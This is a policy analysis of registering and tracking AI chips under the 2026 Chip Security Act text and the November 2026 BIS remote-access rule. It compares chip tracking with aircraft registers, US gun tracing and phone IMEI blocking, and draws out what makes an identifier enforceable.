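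Individual identifiers would matter even more if the United States resumed selling some AI chips to China legally. By 11 May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and NVIDIA has since said it stopped its H200 shipments to China. If licensed H200s had arrived, a timing check could have placed an H200 in Shenzhen but could not have shown whether it was licensed. To determine that, Commerce would have needed a list of the licensed chips.

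### What the June text leaves out

A clause on how to interpret the act sets limits on it. Nothing in the act directs Commerce to:

- require a kill switch, a geographic lock or anything else that may hinder a chip's functions
- mandate location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware
- apply the security requirements to a foundry that does not design the chips
- cover chips that are not designed or marketed for AI data centres
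- regulate chips inside the United States.

The wording of these limits is weaker than a prohibition. Under the clause, nothing in the act may be read as *directing* Commerce to do these things, so the act gives the department no duty to do them. The clause also leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. Lawyers could disagree about whether Commerce might still require a hardware change on its own initiative, though a court would probably ask why Congress listed the exceptions at all.

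The hardware limit favours chips that already have device keys, because their makers could add a timing check through software or firmware. An A100 has no such key, so audits would be the obvious choice for it. Under the act, Commerce would not have to require tamper-detecting casings, even after its later assessments.

The exemption for foundries may not cover requests for information. TSMC would not have to equip NVIDIA's chips with security mechanisms, but Commerce may demand information about a list of activities that includes "manufacture". Commerce could apparently still ask TSMC for production data on exported chips. An auditor would need that data to compare the register with the factory's output.

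Leaving out chips inside the United States creates a larger gap. In the Texas case, front companies allegedly bought NVIDIA GPUs from American sellers, relabelled them and declared them as adapters. No requirement would have applied while the GPUs were in the country, and smugglers disguising them as adapters would have been very unlikely to add a security mechanism before export. Commerce could not have found the GPUs in a record of exported AI chips either. An aircraft register avoids this gap by including domestic aircraft.

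The definition of a covered product also excludes most central processing units (CPUs) and network switches. The NVL72 rack described earlier therefore shouldn't be recorded as 108 chips, because that count includes its CPUs. The definition doesn't settle whether the record should have 72 entries for the GPUs or one for the rack, since a complete computer can also be a covered product.

The main differences between the two versions are:

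| Subject | 2025 bill | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Required check | Location verification | Any accepted mechanism, including audits |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Reporting of suspected diversion | Compulsory for licence holders | Left to Commerce |
| Record of chips | Optional | Optional |
| Who must supply data for it | Holders of licences or other authorisations | Anyone from designer to distributor |
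| Changing how smuggled chips function | Commerce must study methods | No duty to require a kill switch |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional |
| Waiver to protect US competitiveness | None | Available, with notice to Congress |

### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce rule deals with a different way around export controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but appeared free to rent them in other countries. The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give such companies access to a large amount of computing power. It covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in any of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

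The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a figure of about 750 H100s or H200s (roughly 95 eight-GPU servers).

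The limit applies to the combined total of data centres that share computing resources or workloads. Suppose a cloud company rents a Chinese customer 300 H100s at each of three sites. Each site provides about 4.7 million units, well below the limit, but if the sites are linked, the total is about 14.2 million and the company needs a licence. Access through an intermediary also counts. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that renting chips to train models for a covered company can also require a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt.

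The duties continue after export. A supplier must tell the recipient that a later change of use may need a licence, and must ask whether the data centre's customers are covered companies. National Law Review explains that if the data centre cannot or will not answer, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before shipping. Operators that already exceeded the limit when the rule took effect have 90 days to obtain a licence.

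The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company that reports as required can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one.

Parts of the rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export regulations. BIS had also asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. It now maintains that a 2023 rule already banned such rentals, which an article in National Law Review describes as surprising. The licences for the five countries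 seem safer, because they control shipments of hardware, as export rules have long done.

### Which duties depend on knowing where chips are

A supplier needs to know where chips are going when it applies for a licence, but the licence does not show where they are a year later. The customer checks concern companies, so an operator could complete them without listing any serial numbers. Each holder passes the notice to the next recipient, but nobody has to collect the notices in one place.

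The limit on computing power depends more on location. An operator has to know how many chips it has at each site, which sites are linked and how much of their capacity each covered customer can use. Totals are enough for an honest operator, but an official could not tell from them alone whether an operator had counted the same servers at two sites or left out a third. An official who doubted the totals would have to check them against the hardware.

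Suppose an operator reports that it rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company and keeps 2,000 for Malaysian customers. If 500 of the 2,000 are in China, the report is wrong about where those chips are and who uses them, but the customer records could look normal. An inspector would need a list of individual chips to find out which were missing. The rule therefore depends on somebody having reliable inventories, and the Chip Security Act would let Commerce demand them.

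### Malaysia, China and other countries

In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips would need a permit. In November 2026, the trade minister said data centres would also have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

Together, these rules could support a simple check. If data centres disclosed imports of 50,000 H100s and the government had permitted the export of 5,000, the other 45,000 should still be in the country. An H100 uses about 700 watts at full load, so 45,000 would need 31.5 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. A data centre company that claimed to be running them all but drew only 10 megawatts would need to explain the difference. The power figures could not identify the missing chips, though, and low power use could also mean that machines were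 idle.

Other governments have a reason to introduce similar rules, because Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Its possible responses include import restrictions and blacklisting companies. A government might avoid these measures more easily if it could show where its chips were.

In China, some information about chips appears in loan records, such as the Shanghai filings. These filings apparently do not have to identify each machine, since one company's filings included no serial numbers. Because they are meant to protect lenders, they also do not show what operators may have to report privately to the Chinese government.

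| Law or rule | Mark | Register | Location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule (in force) | No | No central register; suppliers keep customer-check records | Destination at shipment |
| Chip Security Act (June 2026 text, not yet law) | No | Optional for Commerce | Required, but an audit or inventory can suffice |
| Malaysian permit | No | No | When chips leave or pass through the country |
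| Malaysian disclosure rule (announced) | Not mentioned | Disclosure of GPU imports | Not mentioned |

### Would tracking drive buyers away?

Opponents argue that a tracking mandate would make American chips less attractive. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article, compares the proposed chip controls to a 1998 law that placed commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. The writer, who voted for that law as a congressman, says it encouraged foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts and advertise them as free of US controls. He fears the same for AI chips because customers who have invested in a competitor's hardware and software are hard to win back.

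The satellite example shows that buyers may avoid a supplier whose government controls what they can do with a product. It fits the November rule better than the Chip Security Act. Satellite buyers faced arms-export rules, and customers in five countries may have to wait for a licence under the November rule. The act would let most sales go ahead if somebody could later confirm where the chips were. A buyer might still object to giving a foreign government that information. A firm that wanted to resell chips to China certainly would, but the act's purpose would be to turn such firms away.

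Townhall also cites Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. This is strong evidence of growing Chinese competition but weak evidence about tracking, because American law already blocked sales of the best American chips in China and no tracking mandate was in force. Judging the act's likely effect would require knowing how many buyers in places such as Malaysia or Brazil would choose Huawei if an American chip came with an audit or a timing check, and whether Huawei could supply them.

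The sponsors reply that tracking could make exports easier. The 2025 bill stated that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible controls and "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* repeats this argument and quotes Representative Moolenaar, who says the act would protect American jobs and industry by making chips harder to steal. The argument is reasonable, and CNAS made a similar one for location checks.

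But the act guarantees buyers nothing in return for accepting checks. Under the June text, Commerce would only recommend where it might relax controls on chips with security mechanisms. A Brazilian company could accept every check and still need a licence under the November rule. That rule already offers easier access in exchange for reporting, but only to companies headquartered in the United States. Extending the same offer to foreign buyers who accept regular checks would make the sponsors' case much stronger.

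The June text addresses some of the industry's concerns by requiring Commerce to estimate costs, consult companies and adapt its regulations to foreign privacy laws. Industry had also said tracking might be infeasible, but NVIDIA weakened that objection by making its own Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some foreign customers.

Commerce could also waive the act's requirements, but only if it found that security mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing export powers had not dealt with the problem of foreign chips outside the scheme. It would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before granting the waiver. Chip companies that wanted a waiver would need figures for sales lost because of tracking, which would be hard to separate from sales lost to export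 licences or cheaper competitors.

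## How far the aircraft comparison carries over

The usual case for a chip register borrows from aviation, and its argument goes like this:

1. Aircraft are traceable because each has a permanent mark from its maker and a registration from a state.
2. AI chips can have both.
3. Therefore governments can make AI chips traceable.

Most chips already have an identifier, and the rest could be given one. A government could open a register if it had a law and a budget for it. But the conclusion follows only if the mark and the registration are what make an aircraft traceable, and if they would work as well on a small object that factories produce by the million.

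### An airliner that is on no register

Suppose somebody owns a Boeing 737 that no state has registered and tries to fly it, which is illegal. The flight plan has to identify the aircraft, and air traffic controllers compare it with what the transponder sends. The airport wants to know whom to bill for the landing. An inspector on the apron can ask for the certificate of registration. An insurer will want the mark and serial number before covering the flight, and a lender will want them before accepting the aircraft as collateral. Mechanics need the maintenance records, which they keep under the serial number, and an airliner without those records is worth far less.

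Most of these people don't work for the register. They check the aircraft's identity because they want to get paid, prevent a collision or avoid a bad loan. An aircraft earns money only when it flies, so its owner faces these checks again on every trip.

These checks are much weaker for a light aircraft that flies between private airstrips with its transponder off, and drug traffickers have long used such aircraft. A light aircraft has the same kind of data plate and registration as an airliner, so the difference in traceability must come largely from the checks. The five Boeing 777s that reached Iran under Madagascan registration marks show that even airliners can evade the checks, at least for one flight.

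A chip in use faces almost no checks by outsiders. After delivery it stays in one building, where it needs electricity, cooling and an occasional repair. The power company doesn't ask for serial numbers, and a cluster can train a model without an internet connection. The aircraft argument therefore leaves out the outside checks that come with an aircraft's normal use.

### Who could check a chip in use

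The maker could refuse to repair unregistered chips, as NVIDIA says it does with diverted ones, but that costs a smuggler's customer very little. If about 0.45% of GPUs need replacing each year, as in the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, the expected annual loss on a $40,000 chip without a warranty is:

0.0045 × $40,000 = $180

Over five years that is $900, or about 2% of the price. Failure rates may be higher in clusters that train large models around the clock, but even at ten times this rate many buyers would accept the loss if they had no legal way to get the chip.

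Software updates would give the maker more influence. New AI software often needs recent drivers, so an owner without updates would gradually be able to run less of it. But a driver is a file, and one registered customer can copy it for everyone else. To prevent this, the maker would have to write drivers that run only after the chip has been authenticated and authorized. Such a driver would be close to a kill switch, which the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require.

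Lenders and insurers could do for data centres what they do for airlines. The Shanghai case, in which a borrower gave the serial number of an NVL72 rack in a loan filing, is an early sign of this. A bank that lends against chips has its own reason to check that they exist and that nobody else has pledged them. If banks also looked up each serial number in a register, unregistered chips would be harder to finance. This would affect a cloud company that borrows to grow, but not a buyer who pays cash.

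Chips could also check each other. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes hardware functions that could verify how a cluster is assembled and, where regulations authorised it, limit how many accelerators can be interconnected. A chip might then join a large cluster only if its neighbours could attest that they were registered. This would be the closest equivalent to air traffic control, because large-scale training needs many connected chips just as a flight needs airspace. It would require new hardware or firmware that owners could not remove, and it would not affect chips already sold.

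Cloud customers could also ask for attestation before they send valuable data to a rented machine. Like an airline's insurer, they would check to protect themselves, so nobody would have to pay them to do it. But a company that smuggled chips for its own use would have no such customers.

### How the quantities compare

Airbus and Boeing delivered about 1,100 airliners in 2024, and other makers delivered roughly 4,000 business jets, propeller aircraft and helicopters. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, or around 8,700 a day. That daily figure exceeds the number of crewed civil aircraft delivered in a year. At that rate, TPUs alone would fill a register the size of the FAA's in about five weeks.

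| | Aircraft | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| New units | About 5,000 a year | About 800,000 TPUs in one quarter |
| Size | Tens of metres long for an airliner | Eight GPUs fit in a server that a pallet can carry |
| Price | Tens of millions of dollars for an airliner | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| Working life | Often 20 to 30 years | Several years |
| Resale | One at a time, with a title search and a new registration | Often in bulk, with no registration |
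| Treaty on registration | Chicago Convention | None |

The FAA can count the aircraft on its register, even though many of the addresses are wrong, but nobody knows how many AI chips are in service. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, but that unit measures computing power, not the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents, because each can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100. The estimates come from company accounts, media reports and analysts, and most of the 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two.

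A register can still work for a large number of items. American gun dealers record the buyer of every gun they sell, and they sold at least 15.8 million in 2022, according to *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, which regulates the dealers. A computer database can handle the volume of chips.

The low price of chips is the bigger obstacle, because it limits how much anyone can spend on checking each one. A $10,000 inspection adds 0.02% to the cost of a $50 million airliner, but 25% to the cost of a $40,000 chip. So chip inspections have to either cover many chips at once, as sampling does, or cost almost nothing, as an automatic timing check does.

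Small clusters of AI chips are easier to hide than large ones. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would therefore need about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from the power company. A cluster of 1,000 would need about 1.4 megawatts and could sit in an ordinary industrial building, which would make it easier to hide than an airliner in use.

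A chip can also be redesigned to escape the rules, because chip rules rely on performance thresholds. An aircraft has to meet certain physical requirements to carry passengers, so an airline can't avoid registration by ordering a slightly different airliner. *OHGOOD*, the proposal for a non-profit register discussed earlier, warns that companies may design around a register's definition of an AI chip, much as NVIDIA developed the H800 and H20 to work around US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's versions for China made up around 15% of its sales while their export was legal.

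The missing treaty matters most for chips that cross borders. The Chicago Convention requires states to tell one another who owns an aircraft, but no state has such a duty for chips. nacicankaya argues that TSMC's production records could show which AI chips exist without anyone having to trust the United States or China. Those records would help count the chips, but Beijing might not regard a Taiwanese company as neutral, and TSMC has no record of what happens to a chip after several resales.

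### Where chips are easier than aircraft

Chips are easier to track than aircraft in some ways. A few companies design most chips, while aircraft come from many builders, including amateurs who assemble their own and choose the serial number.

The chips' destinations are concentrated too. Epoch AI's customs data suggest that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. A register of chips in those two countries would cover about four fifths of the total. The Chip Security Act's record of exported chips would omit those in the United States, so it could cover at most about 28% of the total, and less if it also excluded Chinese-made chips.

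The concentration of AI development in a few companies is of limited help to inspectors, who would miss most of the hardware if they visited only the best-known laboratories. Epoch AI (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the developers with the most computing power. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an essay based on rough estimates, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, out of some 16 million in operation.

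A short working life makes tracking harder in one way and easier in another. The register has to process new chips constantly, but it soon catches up with the old ones. Suppose that the computing power sold each year is 2.5 times that of the year before, which is Epoch AI's estimate of recent growth, and that no chip ever retires. Sales in the latest year are 1, those in the year before are 0.4, then 0.16, and so on. The share that comes from the last two years is:

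(1 + 0.4) ÷ (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …) = 1.4 ÷ 1.67 ≈ 84%

If growth continued at that rate, a register that opened today and recorded only new chips would therefore cover about 84% of all AI computing power in two years. An aircraft register that recorded only new aircraft would take decades to reach that share.

Finally, a chip with a device key can prove its identity remotely, which neither an aircraft's data plate nor its transmitted address can do. If remote identity checks were routine, chip registration could be more reliable than aircraft registration in this respect.

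### Guns: serial numbers without a central register

American law requires licensed makers and importers to put a serial number on every gun, but prohibits a general federal register of owners. ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026) describes the restrictions. Every year from fiscal 1979, Congress barred ATF from spending money to centralise dealers' records, and it made the ban permanent in fiscal 2012. A separate 1986 law prohibits a registry of firearms, their owners or transactions.

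The records therefore stay with the businesses that made and sold each gun, and ATF follows them one at a time:

1. Police recover a gun at a crime scene and send its description and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center.
2. The centre uses the markings to identify the manufacturer or importer and asks which wholesaler or dealer received the gun.
3. It repeats the question at each business in the chain until it reaches the shop that sold the gun to a member of the public.
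4. The shop finds the form that the buyer filled in and gives the centre the name.
5. Police question the buyer, who may be a suspect, a theft victim or somebody who sold the gun years ago.

The centre received 654,879 requests in fiscal 2025, according to ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*. The centre identified a buyer for about 80% of the guns that police recovered in the United States in 2023. ATF (2026) says roughly 75% of requests produce a usable lead, and cites a mass shooting near Los Angeles in January 2023 as an example. California's own system had no result for the gun, but an urgent trace identified the suspect, and police found his vehicle the next day.

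This is an impressive result for a system without a central list of owners. But a trace finds the last known retail buyer, and dealers' records do not cover later private sales. In 2022 and 2023, the buyer and the person who had the gun were the same in only 13% of successful traces. Nobody knew who had possessed the gun in another 31%. Even if those are left out, the two matched in fewer than one case in five:

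105,956 ÷ (105,956 + 460,173) ≈ 19%

A chip register that stopped at the first sale would have much the same weakness.

Gun dealers that close must send their records to ATF within 30 days, and ATF used such records to complete 46% of all traces in 2022 and 2023. Chip resellers and shell companies can disappear much faster than gun shops, so a similar duty could let investigators follow many trails that now end at a firm with no staff. It would work only for firms that had kept honest records. ATF inspected 8,472 of its 127,739 licensees in fiscal 2025, or about one in 15. Its inspectors' most common finding was a failure to keep accurate records of guns received and sold.

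Companies that dislike the idea of a government list of their chips might prefer a search service like the one described in ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025). Large gun makers and wholesalers can volunteer to let ATF search their electronic sales records by serial number only, and the data stay with the company. NVIDIA and its server makers could offer BIS the same kind of search, which would let an investigator trace one suspicious chip without seeing every customer's purchases. It would not reveal missing chips, though, because an investigator needs a serial number to search.

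People disagree about how long to keep such records. ATF proposed in May 2026 to destroy closed dealers' records after 20 or 30 years, partly to calm fears that it was building a register of gun owners. It noted that 89% of successful traces in fiscal 2024 used records less than 20 years old. Parsons (2026), in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, a campaign group's article, objects that more than 50,000 traces in 2025 still relied on closed dealers' records over 20 years old. A chip register could avoid most of this argument. Chips last for several years, so it could delete entries after perhaps ten years and lose little, provided the chips were no longer in use.

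Criminals also file the serial numbers off guns. Stamping a number compresses the metal beneath it, so a laboratory can sometimes use acid to make a filed-off number visible again. ATF runs a forensic programme to identify such guns. Chips are better protected in this respect, because grinding the code off a package doesn't remove the chip ID inside the die.

Some guns never had a serial number. ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment* reports that the number of privately made guns recovered in crimes rose by almost 1,600% between 2017 and 2023. Everytown's *The Supply Side of Violence* cites ATF's total of 92,702 for those years, which was 3% or 4% of all traced crime guns, depending on how one counts. People can make a gun at home with a kit or a printer, but they cannot make an H100 that way.

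The United States does register a few kinds of weapon, such as machine guns, under a 1934 law that Congress based on a tax. After Congress cut the tax to zero for silencers and short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, a Texas court ruled in August 2026 that the government could no longer use its taxing power to require their registration. ATF stopped requiring it nationwide in October, according to National Law Review's *ATF Stops Requiring Certain NFA Approvals and Registrations* (2026). Machine guns, which are still taxed, must still be registered. A chip register that existed only as a condition of export licences could similarly lose its legal basis if a later government stopped requiring the licences.

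### Phones: a number that networks can block

The system for identifying mobile phones comes closer to what a chip register would need, because networks check phones during ordinary use. Each phone has a 15-digit number called the IMEI (International Mobile Equipment Identity). The first eight digits identify the model, the next six identify the individual phone, and the last is a check digit that catches typing errors. When a phone connects, the network can check its IMEI against a list of stolen phones, and it refuses service if the number is listed. Operators share their lists, so other networks can block the phone too.

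A phone reports its IMEI without proving it, so a thief with the right tools can program in another number. The phone's SIM card is much better protected. It contains a secret key and, much like a GPU in attestation, has to answer a random challenge before the network lets it make calls. Networks had a strong reason to protect the SIM because they lose money if somebody copies it, but they lose little when a stolen phone keeps working, since its new user also pays for calls.

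In 2002, Britain made it a crime to change an IMEI without the manufacturer's permission, punishable by up to five years in prison. Such a law is hard to enforce when the change takes minutes and can't be seen. Large numbers of phones can also end up with the same IMEI. In 2020, police in the Indian city of Meerut reported that more than 13,500 phones of one brand were using a single number. Blocking that number to stop one thief would have cut off thousands of innocent customers. A chip register that relied on numbers reported by software would face the same problem whenever a duplicate appeared.

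A stolen phone that is blocked in London can also still work normally abroad, because many foreign networks do not use the shared list. London's Metropolitan Police told a parliamentary committee in 2025 that about three quarters of phones stolen in the city went abroad, 28% of them to China or Hong Kong. Smuggled chips likewise tend to go to places where the authorities do not want to enforce such a list.

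Apple's Activation Lock deals with this better. Since 2013, an erased iPhone has needed the previous owner's password before Apple's servers will reactivate it, in any country. City officials announced in 2015 that, in the year after the lock appeared, iPhone thefts had fallen by 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco, and smartphone thefts in London had halved. These figures don't come from a controlled experiment, and police were also working against phone theft at the time. But early data from New York showed thefts of Samsung phones rising while iPhone thefts fell, which suggests that the lock mattered and that some thieves switched brands. If NVIDIA's chips were the only ones with strong checks, smugglers might likewise switch to AMD's.

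The lock did not end phone theft. Thieves can trick owners into giving up their passwords, and a locked phone still has a screen, a camera and other parts to sell. London recorded about 80,000 stolen phones in 2024. The police asked Apple and Google to go further and cut stolen phones off from their online services, but Apple worried that fraudsters would report other people's phones as stolen. False reports would cost much more with chips. A competitor or a former business partner could stop a company's work by falsely reporting 10,000 GPUs as stolen, so any blocking system would need to require proof of ownership and offer a quick appeal.

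### What makes an identifier enforceable

Aircraft, guns and phones all have serial numbers, so the number alone can't explain why some are easier to control than others. They differ more in who reads it, and in what that person can refuse:

| Item | Who reads the identifier in normal use? | What can they refuse? | Where does it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Controllers, airports, insurers, lenders, mechanics | Flights, cover, credit and repairs | Where officials accept or fail to notice false marks |
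| Gun | Nobody, until police recover it | Nothing | After the first private sale |
| Phone on a blocking list | Mobile networks | Calls and data | Abroad, or after somebody changes the number |
| Phone with Activation Lock | The maker's servers | Use of the phone | When thieves get the password or sell the parts |
| AI chip today | The maker, if the operator enrols | Warranty, support and perhaps new chips | Where the holder needs none of these |

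An identifier is enforceable when the holder cannot avoid having it checked and the checker can withhold something the holder needs. The check must also work wherever the item is useful, which is why Apple's servers deter thieves whom a British blocking list does not. The identifier must also be hard to copy, or the checker will penalize the wrong owner. Guns meet almost none of these conditions while they are in use. Their serial numbers still help solve crimes, but only after somebody has found the gun.

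The aircraft argument therefore applies to chips only if somebody will regularly check chips in use and can make an unregistered chip less valuable. This is plausible for a large cloud company in Malaysia or Brazil. It wants the next generation of chips, loans to pay for them and customers who care about security, so NVIDIA, the company's bank and its customers can all ask for proof that its chips are registered. NVIDIA's rule for foreign cloud companies already makes use of their desire for new chips.

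Such pressure is much less plausible for a chip that has already reached a buyer in China. That buyer may have no legal way to get the next generation of chips, so threatening to withhold it would have no effect. The buyer can also pay cash, repair the hardware locally and keep it offline. Such a buyer would feel pressure only if the chip stopped working without fresh permission. Honest owners would then depend on the maker and its government in the same way, whereas an aircraft's owner does not have to give the builder a way to ground it.
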